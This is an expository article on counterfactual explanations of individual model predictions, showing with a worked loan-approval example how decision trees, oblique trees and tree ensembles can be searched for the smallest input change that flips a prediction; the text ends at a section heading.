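# Counterfactual explanations of individual predictions, and how decision trees suggest them

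## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation explains a single prediction of a model by giving a change to the inputs that would have produced a different prediction. The usual example is a refused loan. An applicant who earns 36,000 a year asks the bank why it turned her down, and the bank replies, "Had your income been above 40,000, you would have been approved." The bank has told her one fact about her that mattered and the value that would have changed the outcome, without describing how its software works.

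An *instance* is one case that a model receives, such as a loan applicant. The values of its *features*, such as income, debt ratio and years in the present job, describe it. The *model* is the rule that turns those values into an output, called the *prediction*. A program usually derives this rule from records of past cases. The prediction may be a class (approve or refuse) or a number, such as an estimated probability of repayment. If changing the applicant's income from 36,000 to 41,000 switches the prediction from refusal to approval, the altered instance is a *counterfactual*, and the statement of what changed is the counterfactual explanation.

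### Why this outcome and not that one

Most people who ask "Why did the bank refuse me?" have a second event in mind, such as being accepted. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 social-science publications on explanation and found that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, a finding he thought most AI researchers had missed. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the one that didn't the foil. The same question can have several foils, and an answer that suits one may fail for another. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain that just as well.

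For a refused loan applicant, the foil is normally approval, but she may instead ask why the bank refused her and approved her neighbour. She is then comparing two people, and an explanation that mentions only her own income may not answer her question. Some philosophers also deny that every why-question has an implied foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about, and that a good answer then requires the whole chain of causes. This objection matters little for loans, because the person asking had hoped for a specific different result.

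Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. A full explanation of why a program labelled a picture "beetle" would have to list everything that makes something a beetle, but to explain why it chose "beetle" over "spider", one need only point out that the animal has six legs. Lipton also requires the fact and the foil to have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Comparing a rejected loan applicant with someone who has ten times the income, no debts and thirty years in one job explains almost nothing, although that person would certainly get the loan. It is more useful to compare the applicant with someone nearly identical whom the model approves.

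Given a model *f*, an original instance *x* and some measure *d* of distance between instances, the basic problem is to find an altered instance *x′* for which *f(x′)* is the desired prediction and *d(x, x′)* is as small as possible.

Researchers have settled on several criteria for a good counterfactual, which Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) define formally in *counterfactuals*, a paper on a software package of that name. *Validity* means that the model gives the counterfactual the desired prediction. *Proximity* is the counterfactual's closeness to the original instance under a stated distance measure. Dandl and colleagues use the Gower distance, which divides each numerical change by that feature's range in the data and then averages over all features, so that changes in income and debt ratio are comparable. *Sparsity* means that the counterfactual changes few features.

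*Plausibility* means that the counterfactual resembles cases that occur in the data. Dandl and Molnar, in a book chapter on the method, give the example of a model that predicts rents, where a flat with ten rooms and 20 square metres should not serve as a counterfactual. *Actionability* means that the person concerned could make the change. A landlord cannot use the fact that her flat would fetch more rent if it were 15 square metres larger, but she can decide to allow pets.

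These criteria conflict to some extent. Sparsity and proximity usually go together, because a counterfactual that changes few features tends to lie close to the original. But proximity may conflict with validity, because an instance close to the original also tends to get a similar prediction. Validity is special because an explanation without it is false, while the other criteria affect whether a true explanation is worth giving.

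### A statement about the model

The best-known definition comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score *p′* if those variables had had different values and all others had stayed the same. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have needed £45,000 to get a loan.

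Wachter and colleagues adapted the form of a counterfactual explanation from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows *p* only if they would not believe *p* if *p* were false. Wachter and colleagues changed this condition to say that another fact, *q*, explains a person's belief in *p* when the person would not believe *p* if *q* were false. In their example, someone finds a man trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. His birth sign explains the trust, but it is not evidence that he deserves it. With a model, the prediction takes the place of the belief. The applicant's income explains the refusal in the sense that the refusal depends on it, whether or not income has any causal connection with repaying loans.

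Because of this restriction, anyone who can run the model can check the statement by entering the altered values and reading off the result. Dandl and Molnar describe the features as causes of the prediction, even where they do not cause the outcome the model is meant to predict. The restriction also makes the statement useful for finding faults in the model. If a change of gender or a *lower* income would turn refusal into approval, the counterfactual is worthless as advice, but Dandl and colleagues point out that it may indicate a biased model.

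A claim about the world needs further assumptions. "Earn 41,000 and the bank will lend to you" holds only if the bank still uses the same model when the applicant comes back and nothing else that matters about her has changed. Dandl and colleagues doubt that the second condition holds in cases like this. A rise in income usually comes with a new position and more experience, and the applicant will be older by then. Most methods for finding counterfactuals ignore such links between features, which would have to come from a causal model. The explanation also does not support the stronger claim that higher pay makes people more reliable borrowers.

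The word "counterfactual" causes confusion here because statisticians who study causes also use it. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two uses by which part of an if-then sentence is chosen first. A researcher who studies causes chooses the "if", such as a drug or an advertising campaign, and estimates the "then", generally as an average over many people. Someone looking for a counterfactual explanation fixes the "then" and searches for the "if", usually for one person. In hiring, the causal question might be whether race affects the chance of an interview. A counterfactual explanation might be that one candidate's predicted result would have changed from rejection to interview if her résumé had included Python.

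### How a decision tree predicts

A decision tree is a model made of branching tests. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, called the *split point*, and sends the instance left or right. The sequence of tests an instance goes through is its *path*, which ends at a *leaf* that holds the prediction.

The running example is a small loan tree with four split points and five leaves. It uses income in thousands, the debt ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments) and years in the present job. The first test is whether income is at most 40. If it is, the tree predicts refusal for applicants with a debt ratio above 20%, and predicts approval for the rest only if they have more than 5 years in the job. If income is above 40, the tree predicts approval when the debt ratio is at most 35% and refusal otherwise.

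| Leaf | Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 40 | above 20% | any | refuse |
| 2 | at most 40 | at most 20% | at most 5 | refuse |
| 3 | at most 40 | at most 20% | more than 5 | approve |
| 4 | above 40 | at most 35% | any | approve |
| 5 | above 40 | above 35% | any | refuse |

Each row of the table describes a *leaf region*, the set of all possible applicants who end in that leaf. Because each test checks a single feature, the region is a box with one interval per feature. The boxes do not overlap, and together they cover every possible applicant. All applicants in the same box get the same prediction. For example, applicants with incomes of 12 and 39 get the same result if both have a debt ratio above 20%.

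The example follows two refused applicants, Ana and Ben. Ana has an income of 36, a debt ratio of 30% and 3 years in her job. Ben has the same income and years in his job, but a debt ratio of 38%. Both go left at the first test, fail the second and end in leaf 1. The bank's reply at the start was to Ana. It is true of her, because with an income of 41 and everything else unchanged she would land in leaf 4.

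The figure of 40 can come from a training program, which picks split points from past records, rather than from anyone at the bank. *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes the procedure. The program starts with all the records in one group. It sorts the values of each feature and takes the midpoint between every two neighbouring values as a candidate split point. For each candidate, it measures how mixed the two resulting groups would be, then keeps the candidate that leaves them least mixed.

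Gini impurity is a common measure of how mixed a group is. It is the sum over all classes of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the group that belongs to the class. If borrowers repaid 50 of 100 past loans, the impurity of the whole group is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. A split at an income of 40 might put 60 loans on the left, 15 of them repaid, and 40 on the right, 35 of them repaid. The left group then has an impurity of 0.375 and the right group about 0.219. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.219, or about 0.31. If no other midpoint on any feature gives a lower average, 40 becomes the first split point. The program then repeats the search inside each group, and stops when the tree reaches a set depth, a group has too few records to divide, or the best available split would reduce the impurity too little.

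Two features of this procedure matter for using split points as explanations. First, candidate thresholds are midpoints, so a threshold of 40 may mean only that the nearest incomes in the records were 39 and 41, and any cut between them would have sorted the past loans identically. Second, the search is greedy, taking the best split at each step without looking ahead, and according to the scikit-learn documentation, small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree.

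A *tree ensemble* combines the outputs of many decision trees by voting or adding, as in random forests and boosted trees. An ensemble is more stable than a single tree, but no one path accounts for its prediction.

### Where the idea came from

Philosophers studied sentences of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been" long before anyone applied them to software. David Lewis gave the most influential analysis in a 1973 book, a few years after Robert Stalnaker published a similar theory. Roughly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), such a sentence is true if C holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. Lewis measured closeness by similarity. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true because, in the worlds most like ours where I strike it, the room still has oxygen and the match lights.

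Critics found similarity hard to define. Kit Fine objected using the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war", where the button launches missiles. The sentence seems true, but a world in which he presses the button and a short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does, which would make the sentence false. Lewis replied by ranking the respects in which similarity counts, and further counterexamples followed. People who explain models avoid much of this difficulty by holding every feature constant except those they name and choosing a distance function to stand in for similarity. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge their debt to this philosophical tradition but do not say which distance is right, because they say it depends on the case.

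Work on decision trees for customer relationship management (CRM), a part of marketing, reached a similar idea. In *Mining Optimal Actions for Profitable CRM* (2002), Ling, Chen and colleagues complained that companies used trees to predict which customers would leave but not to find out what would keep them. They proposed searching all the leaves of the tree for the most profitable one to "move" each customer to. In *Postprocessing Decision Trees to Extract Actionable Knowledge* (2003), Yang, Yin and colleagues extended the method to companies that can take only a limited number of actions.

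Both papers use the example of Jack, a bank customer in a leaf where only 20% of customers stay loyal. In another leaf 90% stay loyal, but Jack would have to be a woman to reach it, so the method gives that change a prohibitive cost. In a third leaf 80% stay loyal, and Jack would reach it if the bank raised his level of service, which costs $200. If a fully loyal Jack is worth $1,000, the gain of 60 percentage points is worth $600, for a net gain of $400. Moving him to a fourth leaf, at 50%, would take two changes and yield a net gain of only $50. Yang and colleagues caution that these actions are based on correlations, and that experts should review them before a company acts.

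Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), applied the idea to single predictions. They studied software that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages, where a model may use many thousands of words as features. They defined an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal from the page changes its class. For one page that the model classed as adult, the set included "welcome", which puzzled them until they recalled that such sites often open with a greeting and a request to confirm one's age. They also argued that a classification tree does not directly provide such explanations, because the path to a leaf lists every word the tree tested, including words absent from the page, and does not show which minimal set was responsible for the class.

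Removing words is a narrow kind of change, and Wachter and colleagues objected that the procedure does not carry over easily to quantities such as income. Their 2017 paper extended the approach to tables of numerical features, to help people affected by automated decisions understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. It also made "counterfactual explanation" the standard term, which now covers leaf searches like that of Yang and colleagues as well, although Yang and colleagues were looking for the change most profitable to the company, while Wachter and colleagues wanted the smallest change that would give the applicant a different answer.

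## Reading counterfactuals off a single decision tree

A decision tree seems to provide counterfactual explanations without extra work. In a textbook chapter on decision trees, Christoph Molnar observes that every split point suggests one, namely that the tree would have made a different prediction if the feature had been above the threshold instead of below it. A bank employee with a printout of the tree could read such an explanation off a refused applicant's path.

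Changing the outcome of one test in a decision tree sometimes changes the prediction. Kacper Sokol's lecture slides on decision trees use a tree that sorts iris flowers into three species. The tree first tests whether the petal is at most 2.45 centimetres long, and if so, predicts setosa. One such flower has a petal 1.3 centimetres long and 0.2 wide. Sokol points out that if the petal had been 2.7 centimetres long, the tree would have predicted versicolor. For this flower, that prediction holds only for lengths above 2.45 and up to 4.95 centimetres, because the tree tests petal length again at 4.95. At 5 centimetres, it would predict the third species, virginica.

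The loan tree gives worse results. Ana (income 36, debt ratio 30%, 3 years in the job) reaches leaf 1 through two splits, at an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 20%. "Had your income been above 40, you would have been approved" is true, because the only remaining test on that side of the tree is whether the debt ratio is at most 35%, and hers is 30%. "Had your debt ratio been at most 20%, you would have been approved" is false, because the tree would then test whether she has more than 5 years in her job. She has only 3, so she would end in leaf 2, which also predicts refusal.

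Both sentences are false for Ben, whose debt ratio is 38%. With an income of 41 he would reach the 35% test and fail it, and with a debt ratio of 20% he would fail the test on years, just as Ana would. A higher income helps him only if his debt ratio also crosses the 35% split. That split is not on his path, so retracing the steps that led to his refusal would not reveal it.

Crossing a split point moves an applicant into another branch of the tree, and the sentence is true only if she already passes the remaining tests on a path to a leaf with the desired prediction. If the branch is a single leaf with that prediction, no tests remain. Everyone in leaf 2, for example, would get the loan with a little more than 5 years in the job. Molnar also describes the what-if scenarios as the other leaves of the tree, which avoids the problem because the path to a leaf includes every condition for reaching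 it.

### Searching leaf by leaf

Every counterfactual falls in some leaf, and in an ordinary tree every leaf region is a box. To find the nearest counterfactual, a program can list the leaves with the desired prediction, find the nearest point in each box and keep the nearest of those points. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2019) describes this procedure in a survey of many kinds of model. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) shows that no counterfactual is closer than the one this procedure finds.

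The nearest point in a box is easy to find because each feature has its own interval. The applicant's value stays the same if it is already inside the interval and otherwise moves to the nearer end. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada write this as the median of the present value and the two ends of the interval. In leaf 4 the debt ratio runs from 0 to 35, so Ben's new value is the median of 38, 0 and 35, which is 35.

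The distance from an instance to a box is then

*D* = Σ *wⱼ* · max(0, *lⱼ* − *xⱼ*, *xⱼ* − *uⱼ*)

where *xⱼ* is the instance's value for feature *j*, *lⱼ* and *uⱼ* are the lower and upper ends of the leaf's interval, *wⱼ* is a weight, and the sum runs over all features. The maximum is zero for a value inside the interval and otherwise equals the gap to the nearer end.

The weights put income, debt ratio and years in the job on a common scale. Suppose £10,000 of income, 10 percentage points of debt ratio and 5 years in the job each count as one unit. The loan tree has two leaves that predict approval, and the distances to them are as follows.

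| Applicant | Target leaf | Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Ana | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Ben | 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

Leaf 4 is nearer for both Ana and Ben. The bank can tell Ana that an income above 40 would have been enough, and Ben that he would have needed both an income above 40 and a debt ratio of at most 35%.

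These answers depend on the units. If one unit of income were 2 thousand instead of 10 thousand, reaching leaf 4 would take a change of 2 units, and leaf 3, at 1.4, would become Ana's nearest counterfactual. The tree doesn't determine which unit is right. Artelt and Hammer mention the popular choice of dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median in the training data. This deviation measures how much applicants differ from one another, which may have little to do with how hard it is for one of them to change.

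Another common choice is to square the changes before adding them. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada state that in an ordinary tree the solution is the same with or without squaring. This is correct for the nearest point inside one box, but not for the choice between boxes. Suppose one leaf requires a single change of 1 unit and another requires two changes of 0.6 units each. The first leaf is closer by the plain sum (1 versus 1.2), but the second is closer by the sum of squares (0.72 versus 1).

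The method is fast because the features don't interact inside a box. How far Ben's income has to move doesn't depend on his debt ratio, so the program doesn't have to try combinations of changes. With 20 features and ten candidate values for each, it would have to try 10²⁰ combinations. For the same 20 features, a tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 20,000 subtractions and comparisons. The work is proportional to the number of leaves, and a tree can't have more leaves than it had training records, because the training program never creates an empty leaf. When Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada ran the method on ordinary trees for six datasets, one of them with 784 features, the average time per instance was at most 140 milliseconds.

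They also compared the exact method with Feature Tweaking, which Tolomei and colleagues designed for ensembles. Feature Tweaking was not optimal for a single tree, as Tolomei and colleagues had claimed it was. On data about breast tumours, its counterfactuals were 0.36 away on average, against 0.13 for the exact method. On images of printed letters, the averages were 0.22 and 0.014. On German credit records, Feature Tweaking found a valid counterfactual in only 22% of cases, but this probably understates its performance, because it handles only numerical features and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada had to round its output for the rest.

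#### When a feature may not move

Restrictions are simple to add. If a feature must keep its present value, the program skips every leaf whose interval excludes that value. If a feature can only increase, as age does, the program cuts off the part of each interval below the present value.

Suppose Ana's employer has frozen pay, so her income must stay at 36. This rules out leaf 4, and the nearest counterfactual is now in leaf 3, at a distance of 1.4. She would have needed a debt ratio of at most 20% and more than 5 years in her job. Ben would have needed to meet the same two conditions, at a distance of 2.2. If Ana also can't wait two years, leaf 3 is ruled out as well and no counterfactual is left. Because the program has checked every leaf, it can report with certainty that no permitted change would have reversed the decision, whereas a method that samples altered instances at random could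 report only that it hadn't found one.

### Strict thresholds, categories and numerical predictions

The distances in the table are slightly too small. Leaf 4 requires an income *above* 40, so an applicant with exactly 40 goes left at the first test and is refused. There is no smallest number above 40, so strictly speaking Ana has no nearest counterfactual. The usual remedy is to put the counterfactual a small step, such as one pound, past the threshold. The debt ratio needs no step because leaf 4 admits a ratio of exactly 35%. Artelt and Hammer found that they could often ignore the difference between "above" and "at least" in practice, which they tentatively attribute to rounding inside the computer. It is still safer to run each counterfactual through the tree before giving it to anyone.

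Rounding can also mislead someone reading the tree. The printed iris tree in Sokol's slides gives the first threshold as 2.45, but the program's code uses 2.449999988079071. A petal of exactly 2.45 centimetres therefore goes left according to the printout but right according to the code.

Categorical features, such as type of employment, have no order, so the search can't simply move to the nearer end of an interval. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada replace a feature that has, say, five categories with five yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which must be "yes". For an ordinary tree, the program tries each category that the leaf allows and keeps the one that requires the smallest change. They also tried treating the columns as ordinary numbers, letting the search settle on something like 0.6 "employee" and 0.4 "self-employed", and then choosing the category with the larger value. The result could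 be far from the best one, and the rounded instance sometimes did not get the desired prediction.

A regression tree predicts a number, and each leaf holds the average outcome of the training records that reached it. The search works as before, except that the tree can predict only the numbers in its leaves. Molnar's chapter uses a tree to predict how many bicycles a rental company will hire out in a day. After the 430th day of records, it predicts about 4,600 for days up to 12 degrees and 6,600 for warmer ones, and its other two leaves hold 1,800 and 3,900. If the manager asks what would have produced a prediction of 5,000 on a recent cold day, there is no answer, because no leaf holds that number. Artelt and Hammer suggest asking for a range instead. If the manager asks for at least 5,000, the 6,600 leaf qualifies, and the explanation is that the temperature would have had to be above 12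 degrees.

### Trees that split on weighted sums

An *oblique* decision tree tests a weighted sum of features at each node, while an ordinary tree tests a single feature. An oblique loan tree might test whether income minus half the debt ratio is above 25. Ana's figure is 36 − 15 = 21, so she falls 4 short. The boundary runs diagonally, so the leaf regions have slanted sides instead of being boxes.

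Each feature no longer has a separate interval, because how far one has to move depends on the other. Ana could make up the 4 points with 4 thousand more income, a debt ratio 8 points lower, or some mixture of the two. The choice of distance now matters inside the leaf as well. In the units used above, minimising the total size of the changes gives the sparser answer of changing income alone, for a total of 0.4, since raising income by one unit adds 10 to the sum and lowering the debt ratio by one unit adds only 5. Minimising the sum of the squared changes gives a mixture, with income up by 3.2 thousand to 39.2 and the debt ratio down by 1.6 points to 28.4%.

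Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada showed that the search through the leaves still works for such trees. For each leaf, the program gives the slanted boundaries and the distance to a standard solver, which finds the exact minimum. The problem is a linear program if the distance adds up absolute changes and a quadratic program if it adds up squared changes. Both are routine to solve unless there are many categorical features. In their tests, the average time per instance ranged from 2 to 810 milliseconds, depending on the data.

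Oblique trees are worth this trouble because they can be smaller and more accurate. On images of handwritten digits, the ordinary tree had a depth of 19 and misclassified 11.9% of the test images, while the oblique tree had a depth of 9 and misclassified 5.2%. A random forest misclassified only 3.1%. On the German credit data, the oblique tree had the lowest error, 18.5% against 23.5% for the ordinary tree and 21.9% for the forest, although the test set contained only 200 applicants. However, people can no longer read the splits. "Had your income minus half your debt ratio been above 25" is of little use to Ana, and a real oblique split may involve dozens of features, so she needs a computed counterfactual more than she would with an ordinary tree.

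One example from census records is a 25-year-old machine operator, a Black man born in the United States who left school in the 11th grade. The oblique tree predicts that he earns less than $50,000 a year. The nearest counterfactual changed his race, changed his native country to Peru and added a capital loss of 1. When Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada held race, sex and native country fixed, the nearest counterfactual had a vocational degree, a spouse in the armed forces and a working week of 39 hours instead of 40. When they also fixed his education and family situation, the nearest counterfactual was a federal employee in the armed forces. All three counterfactuals are valid and each is the closest one that the restrictions allow, which is all that an exact search guarantees.

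One way to avoid such oddities is to search only among records of real people. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tried this too, but the nearest suitable record was usually much further away than the exact counterfactual, and restrictions soon ruled out most candidates. On the tumour data, this search found a counterfactual in every case when all nine features could change, in 77% of cases when one had to keep its value, and in 17% when two did. The exact method found one every time.

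### Deep trees and short explanations

The loan tree is small enough to print on a page, but Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's ordinary tree for the digits was 19 levels deep. A path of 19 tests is a poor explanation, even if each test is easy to understand. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Desiderata for Interpretability*, proposed counterfactuals to avoid this problem. They argue that the quality of a counterfactual explanation does not depend on the tree's depth and width, because it lists only the changes, not the whole path.

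Their method first collects every condition in the tree. In the loan tree these are "income at most 40", "debt ratio at most 20%", "years at most 5" and "debt ratio at most 35%". For each leaf, a condition is true, false or, if the path to that leaf doesn't test it, not applicable. The program compares each pair of leaves and stores in a matrix how many conditions would have to change, and which ones. To explain a prediction, it looks up the applicant's leaf and picks the other leaf that takes the fewest changes to reach.

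Applicants in the same leaf can differ on a condition marked "not applicable". Ana and Ben are both in leaf 1, so they share a row of the matrix. The path to leaf 1 does not test whether the debt ratio is at most 35%, but Ana meets that condition and Ben does not. The program therefore has to check each applicant's own values, and Sokol and Flach's two-page paper does not explain how. Counting conditions also ignores the size of each change. To reach leaf 4, Ben needs an income 4 thousand higher and a debt ratio 3 points lower, and a plain count would rate this the same as any other two changes, however large.

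Sokol and Flach also want an explanation to state the circumstances in which it holds, since people tend to generalise too far from a single case. In their example, a loan applicant is told that earning £10,000 more would have been enough, provided that the mortgage and the job stay the same. The conditions of the target leaf seem to supply such provisos automatically. Ana would be told that an income above 40 is enough, provided her debt ratio is no higher than 35%.

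A counterfactual is often shorter than the path through the tree, but a deep tree can still require a long one. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least one of ten faults, such as a missed payment or an unpaid fine. A tree for this rule tests the faults one after another and refuses as soon as it finds one. An applicant with only the tenth fault has a path of ten tests, but the counterfactual changes a single feature, which supports Sokol and Flach's claim about depth. An applicant with all ten faults has a path of one test, but his counterfactual has to change ten features. Sokol and Flach argue for the method but left tests with users to later work, so their paper doesn't show that people understand its output better.

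#### Redundant tests

For the applicant with only the tenth fault, the path is also a needlessly long explanation, because that fault is enough for refusal whatever the results of the nine tests before it. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) uses essentially this example to prove that a path can contain any number of unnecessary tests, even in the smallest tree that represents the rule correctly.

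To find which features on a path are necessary for its prediction, a program lets each feature in turn take any value while the others stay within the limits the path sets. If a leaf with a different prediction becomes reachable, the feature is necessary and the program restores its limits. If not, the program leaves the feature out of the explanation.

In the loan tree, three of the five paths contain a redundant test. On the path to leaf 5, the test for an income above 40 is redundant because a debt ratio above 35% leads to refusal at any income. On the path to leaf 2, the debt test is redundant because a low income and at most 5 years in the job guarantee refusal. On the path to leaf 3, the income test is redundant because an applicant with a debt ratio of at most 20% and more than 5 years in the job gets approval at any income. If a program copied its provisos from leaf 3, it would produce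 an explanation that Ana could get the loan with less debt and more years in her job, provided she earned no more than 40. That proviso is misleading, since a pay rise would not stop her from getting the loan.

Izza and colleagues measured how often paths in decision trees contain redundant features, using 67 public datasets and two training programs. On average, 32.1% of paths had at least one redundant feature in trees from the program whose makers promote it for interpretable trees, and 46.9% did in trees from the other. For one set of lending records, the figure was 73%. They also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers and found redundant tests in every one. In trees that researchers had optimised to be as small and accurate as possible, between 55% and 75% of paths had redundant features. In one deep tree for thyroid data, a path had 40 tests, although the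 values of five or six features were enough to determine the prediction.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. The evidence equally supports the milder conclusion that people should not present the raw path as the explanation. Removing the redundant features took well under a second per tree on average.

#### Contrastive reasons

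Logicians call the features that remain after this pruning a *sufficient reason*, a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any were removed. The matching concept for counterfactuals is a *contrastive reason*, a set of features that together can change the prediction, while no smaller part of the set can. Ana has two contrastive reasons, {income} and {debt ratio, years in job}. Ben also has two, {income, debt ratio} and {debt ratio, years in job}.

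Izza and colleagues prove that every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Ben's debt ratio of 38% is a sufficient reason on its own, since it leads to refusal whatever his income and years in the job. Every counterfactual for Ben must therefore include a lower debt ratio, and the bank could tell him this before discussing any particular figures.

A prediction can have far more sufficient reasons than contrastive ones. Each contrastive reason corresponds to a path with a different prediction, so an instance can't have more of them than the tree has such paths, and a program can list them all quickly. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) found an image of a handwritten digit for which a tree's prediction had more than 482 billion sufficient reasons. They illustrate both kinds with a small tree that recognises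 Cattleya orchids. It classifies a plant with fragrant, large flowers, one or two leaves and a sympodial growth habit as a Cattleya. The prediction would change if the plant were not sympodial, if it had no fragrance and a different number of leaves, or if its flowers were neither fragrant nor large.

PyXAI, a Python library built on this theory, computes contrastive reasons for trained trees. According to its documentation page *Decision Tree Explanations*, it treats each node as a yes-or-no condition such as "*x*₄ ≥ 0.5", so it can handle numerical features with the same logic as in the orchid example. Another page, *Contrastive Reasons*, explains that the software returns the reasons in order of size, starting with the minimal ones, which contain the fewest conditions. In one example, it finds 14 contrastive reasons for one man's prediction from a 584-node tree trained on records of criminal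 defendants. That is few enough for a person to read through, unlike the tree itself.

Software that treats thresholds as separate conditions must still track which ones apply to the same feature, because reversing one can contradict another. Ben's debt ratio, for example, is above 20% and also above 35%. If the software reversed only the first condition, it would describe an applicant whose debt ratio was both at most 20% and above 35%.

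A contrastive reason also lists which features have to change, but not by how much. Both of Ben's contain two features, so they are the same size, but their leaf distances are 0.7 and 2.2. In a tree with only yes-or-no features, like the orchid tree, the number of features is the only measure of the change. For incomes and debts, searching the leaves is more useful, and a bank could use the list of contrastive reasons to show which other combinations of features to change exist.

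### The sharpness of thresholds

Even a correct counterfactual from a tree can suggest more precision than the data support. Molnar gives the example of a house-price calculator that uses a decision tree with a split at 100.5 square metres. The owners of a house measure 99 square metres, and the calculator gives a price of 200,000 euros. They then remember a 2-square-metre storage room with a sloping wall, and aren't sure whether to count all of it or only half. The calculator still gives 200,000 euros for 100 square metres, but 205,000 for 101.

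The counterfactual explanation for the owners is that the estimate would have been 205,000 euros had the house been larger than 100.5 square metres. This is exactly true of the model, in which the metre from 99 to 100 adds nothing and the next adds 5,000 euros. Actual house prices rise gradually with size, which a tree can approximate only in steps. The location of a step may also be partly accidental, because the training program puts it midway between two neighbouring values in the records.

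The leaf-by-leaf method makes this problem more noticeable because it always stops at the edge of the box. A counterfactual income of 40,001 is the most likely to fail if the bank measures income a little differently or if retraining the tree moves the split point. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada suggest shrinking every box by a margin before measuring the distances. With a margin of 2 thousand for income and 2 points for the debt ratio, Ana's counterfactual has an income of 42 thousand and a cost of 0.6. Ben's has an income of 42 thousand and a debt ratio of 33%, and its cost rises from 0.7 to 1.1. A box narrower than twice the margin disappears, so a large margin can remove some counterfactuals.

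Adding the margin makes the explanation a less exact account of the decision. "You would have been approved with an income of 42,000" is true, but it lets Ana believe that 41,000 would have been too little. The bank could avoid this by giving her both numbers, the threshold to explain why it refused her and the safer figure in case she wants to apply again.

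## Random forests and boosted trees

A single tree is easy to search, but an ensemble of trees often predicts better, as a random forest did on the digit images that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada used. A random forest grows each tree from a different random sample of the records and combines their predictions by vote. Boosting grows the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their scores. In both methods, an applicant's record reaches one leaf in every tree. Crossing a split point therefore changes the output of some trees, but it may not change the overall prediction.

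### Three trees that vote

Suppose the bank replaces its loan tree with three smaller ones and approves anyone who gets at least two votes. Tree T1 votes for approval if income is above 40, T2 if income is above 50 and the debt ratio is at most 35%, and T3 if the debt ratio is at most 25%. Ana, with an income of 36 and a debt ratio of 30%, gets no votes.

An income above 40 would have got Ana the loan under the old tree, but now it would get her only T1's vote. The two thresholds for income and the two for the debt ratio divide applicants into nine groups, and everyone in a group gets the same number of votes.

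| Income | Debt ratio at most 25% | Debt ratio 25% to 35% | Debt ratio above 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 to 50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| above 50 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each group is a box, like a leaf region, but need not be a leaf of any tree. For example, the group with incomes between 40 and 50 and debt ratios of at most 25% is the overlap of three leaves: the leaves of T1 and T3 that predict approval, and the leaf of T2 that predicts refusal for all incomes up to 50.

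A program that repairs one tree at a time doesn't search for such overlaps. Moving Ana into the approving leaf of T1 or T3 gains her one vote. Moving her into T2's requires an income above 50, which also satisfies T1, so she gets two votes and the loan. This change has a size of 1.4 in the units used for the single tree, where 10 thousand of income or 10 percentage points of debt ratio count as 1. But Ana could also satisfy T1 and T3 together with an income above 40 and a debt ratio of 25%, a change of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The first answer suggests that she needed £14,000 more a year, when £4,000 more and somewhat less debt would have been enough.

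The cruder search still finds the nearest counterfactual for Ben, whose debt ratio is 38%. Repairing T2 takes a change of 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7, and repairing T1 and T3 together takes 0.4 + 1.3, which is also 1.7. For the other applicant, the same search overstates the distance to the nearest counterfactual by more than half.

In a boosted model, the size of each tree's contribution also matters. Suppose T1 and T3 each add 0.2 for approval and subtract 0.2 for refusal, T2 adds or subtracts 0.5, and the bank approves anyone whose total is above zero. An income of 41 with a debt ratio of 25% now gives 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.1, so it no longer gets Ana the loan. Her nearest counterfactual is an income above 50, which gives a total of 0.5. Many random forests, including those of scikit-learn, also add up graded scores. Researchers call this soft voting, as opposed to hard voting, in which each tree casts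 one whole vote.

With only nine groups, a program can check them all. A forest of 100 trees, each five levels deep, can have 3,100 split points. If these are spread evenly over ten features, each feature has 311 intervals, so there are nearly 10²⁵ combinations of intervals.

### How hard the search can be

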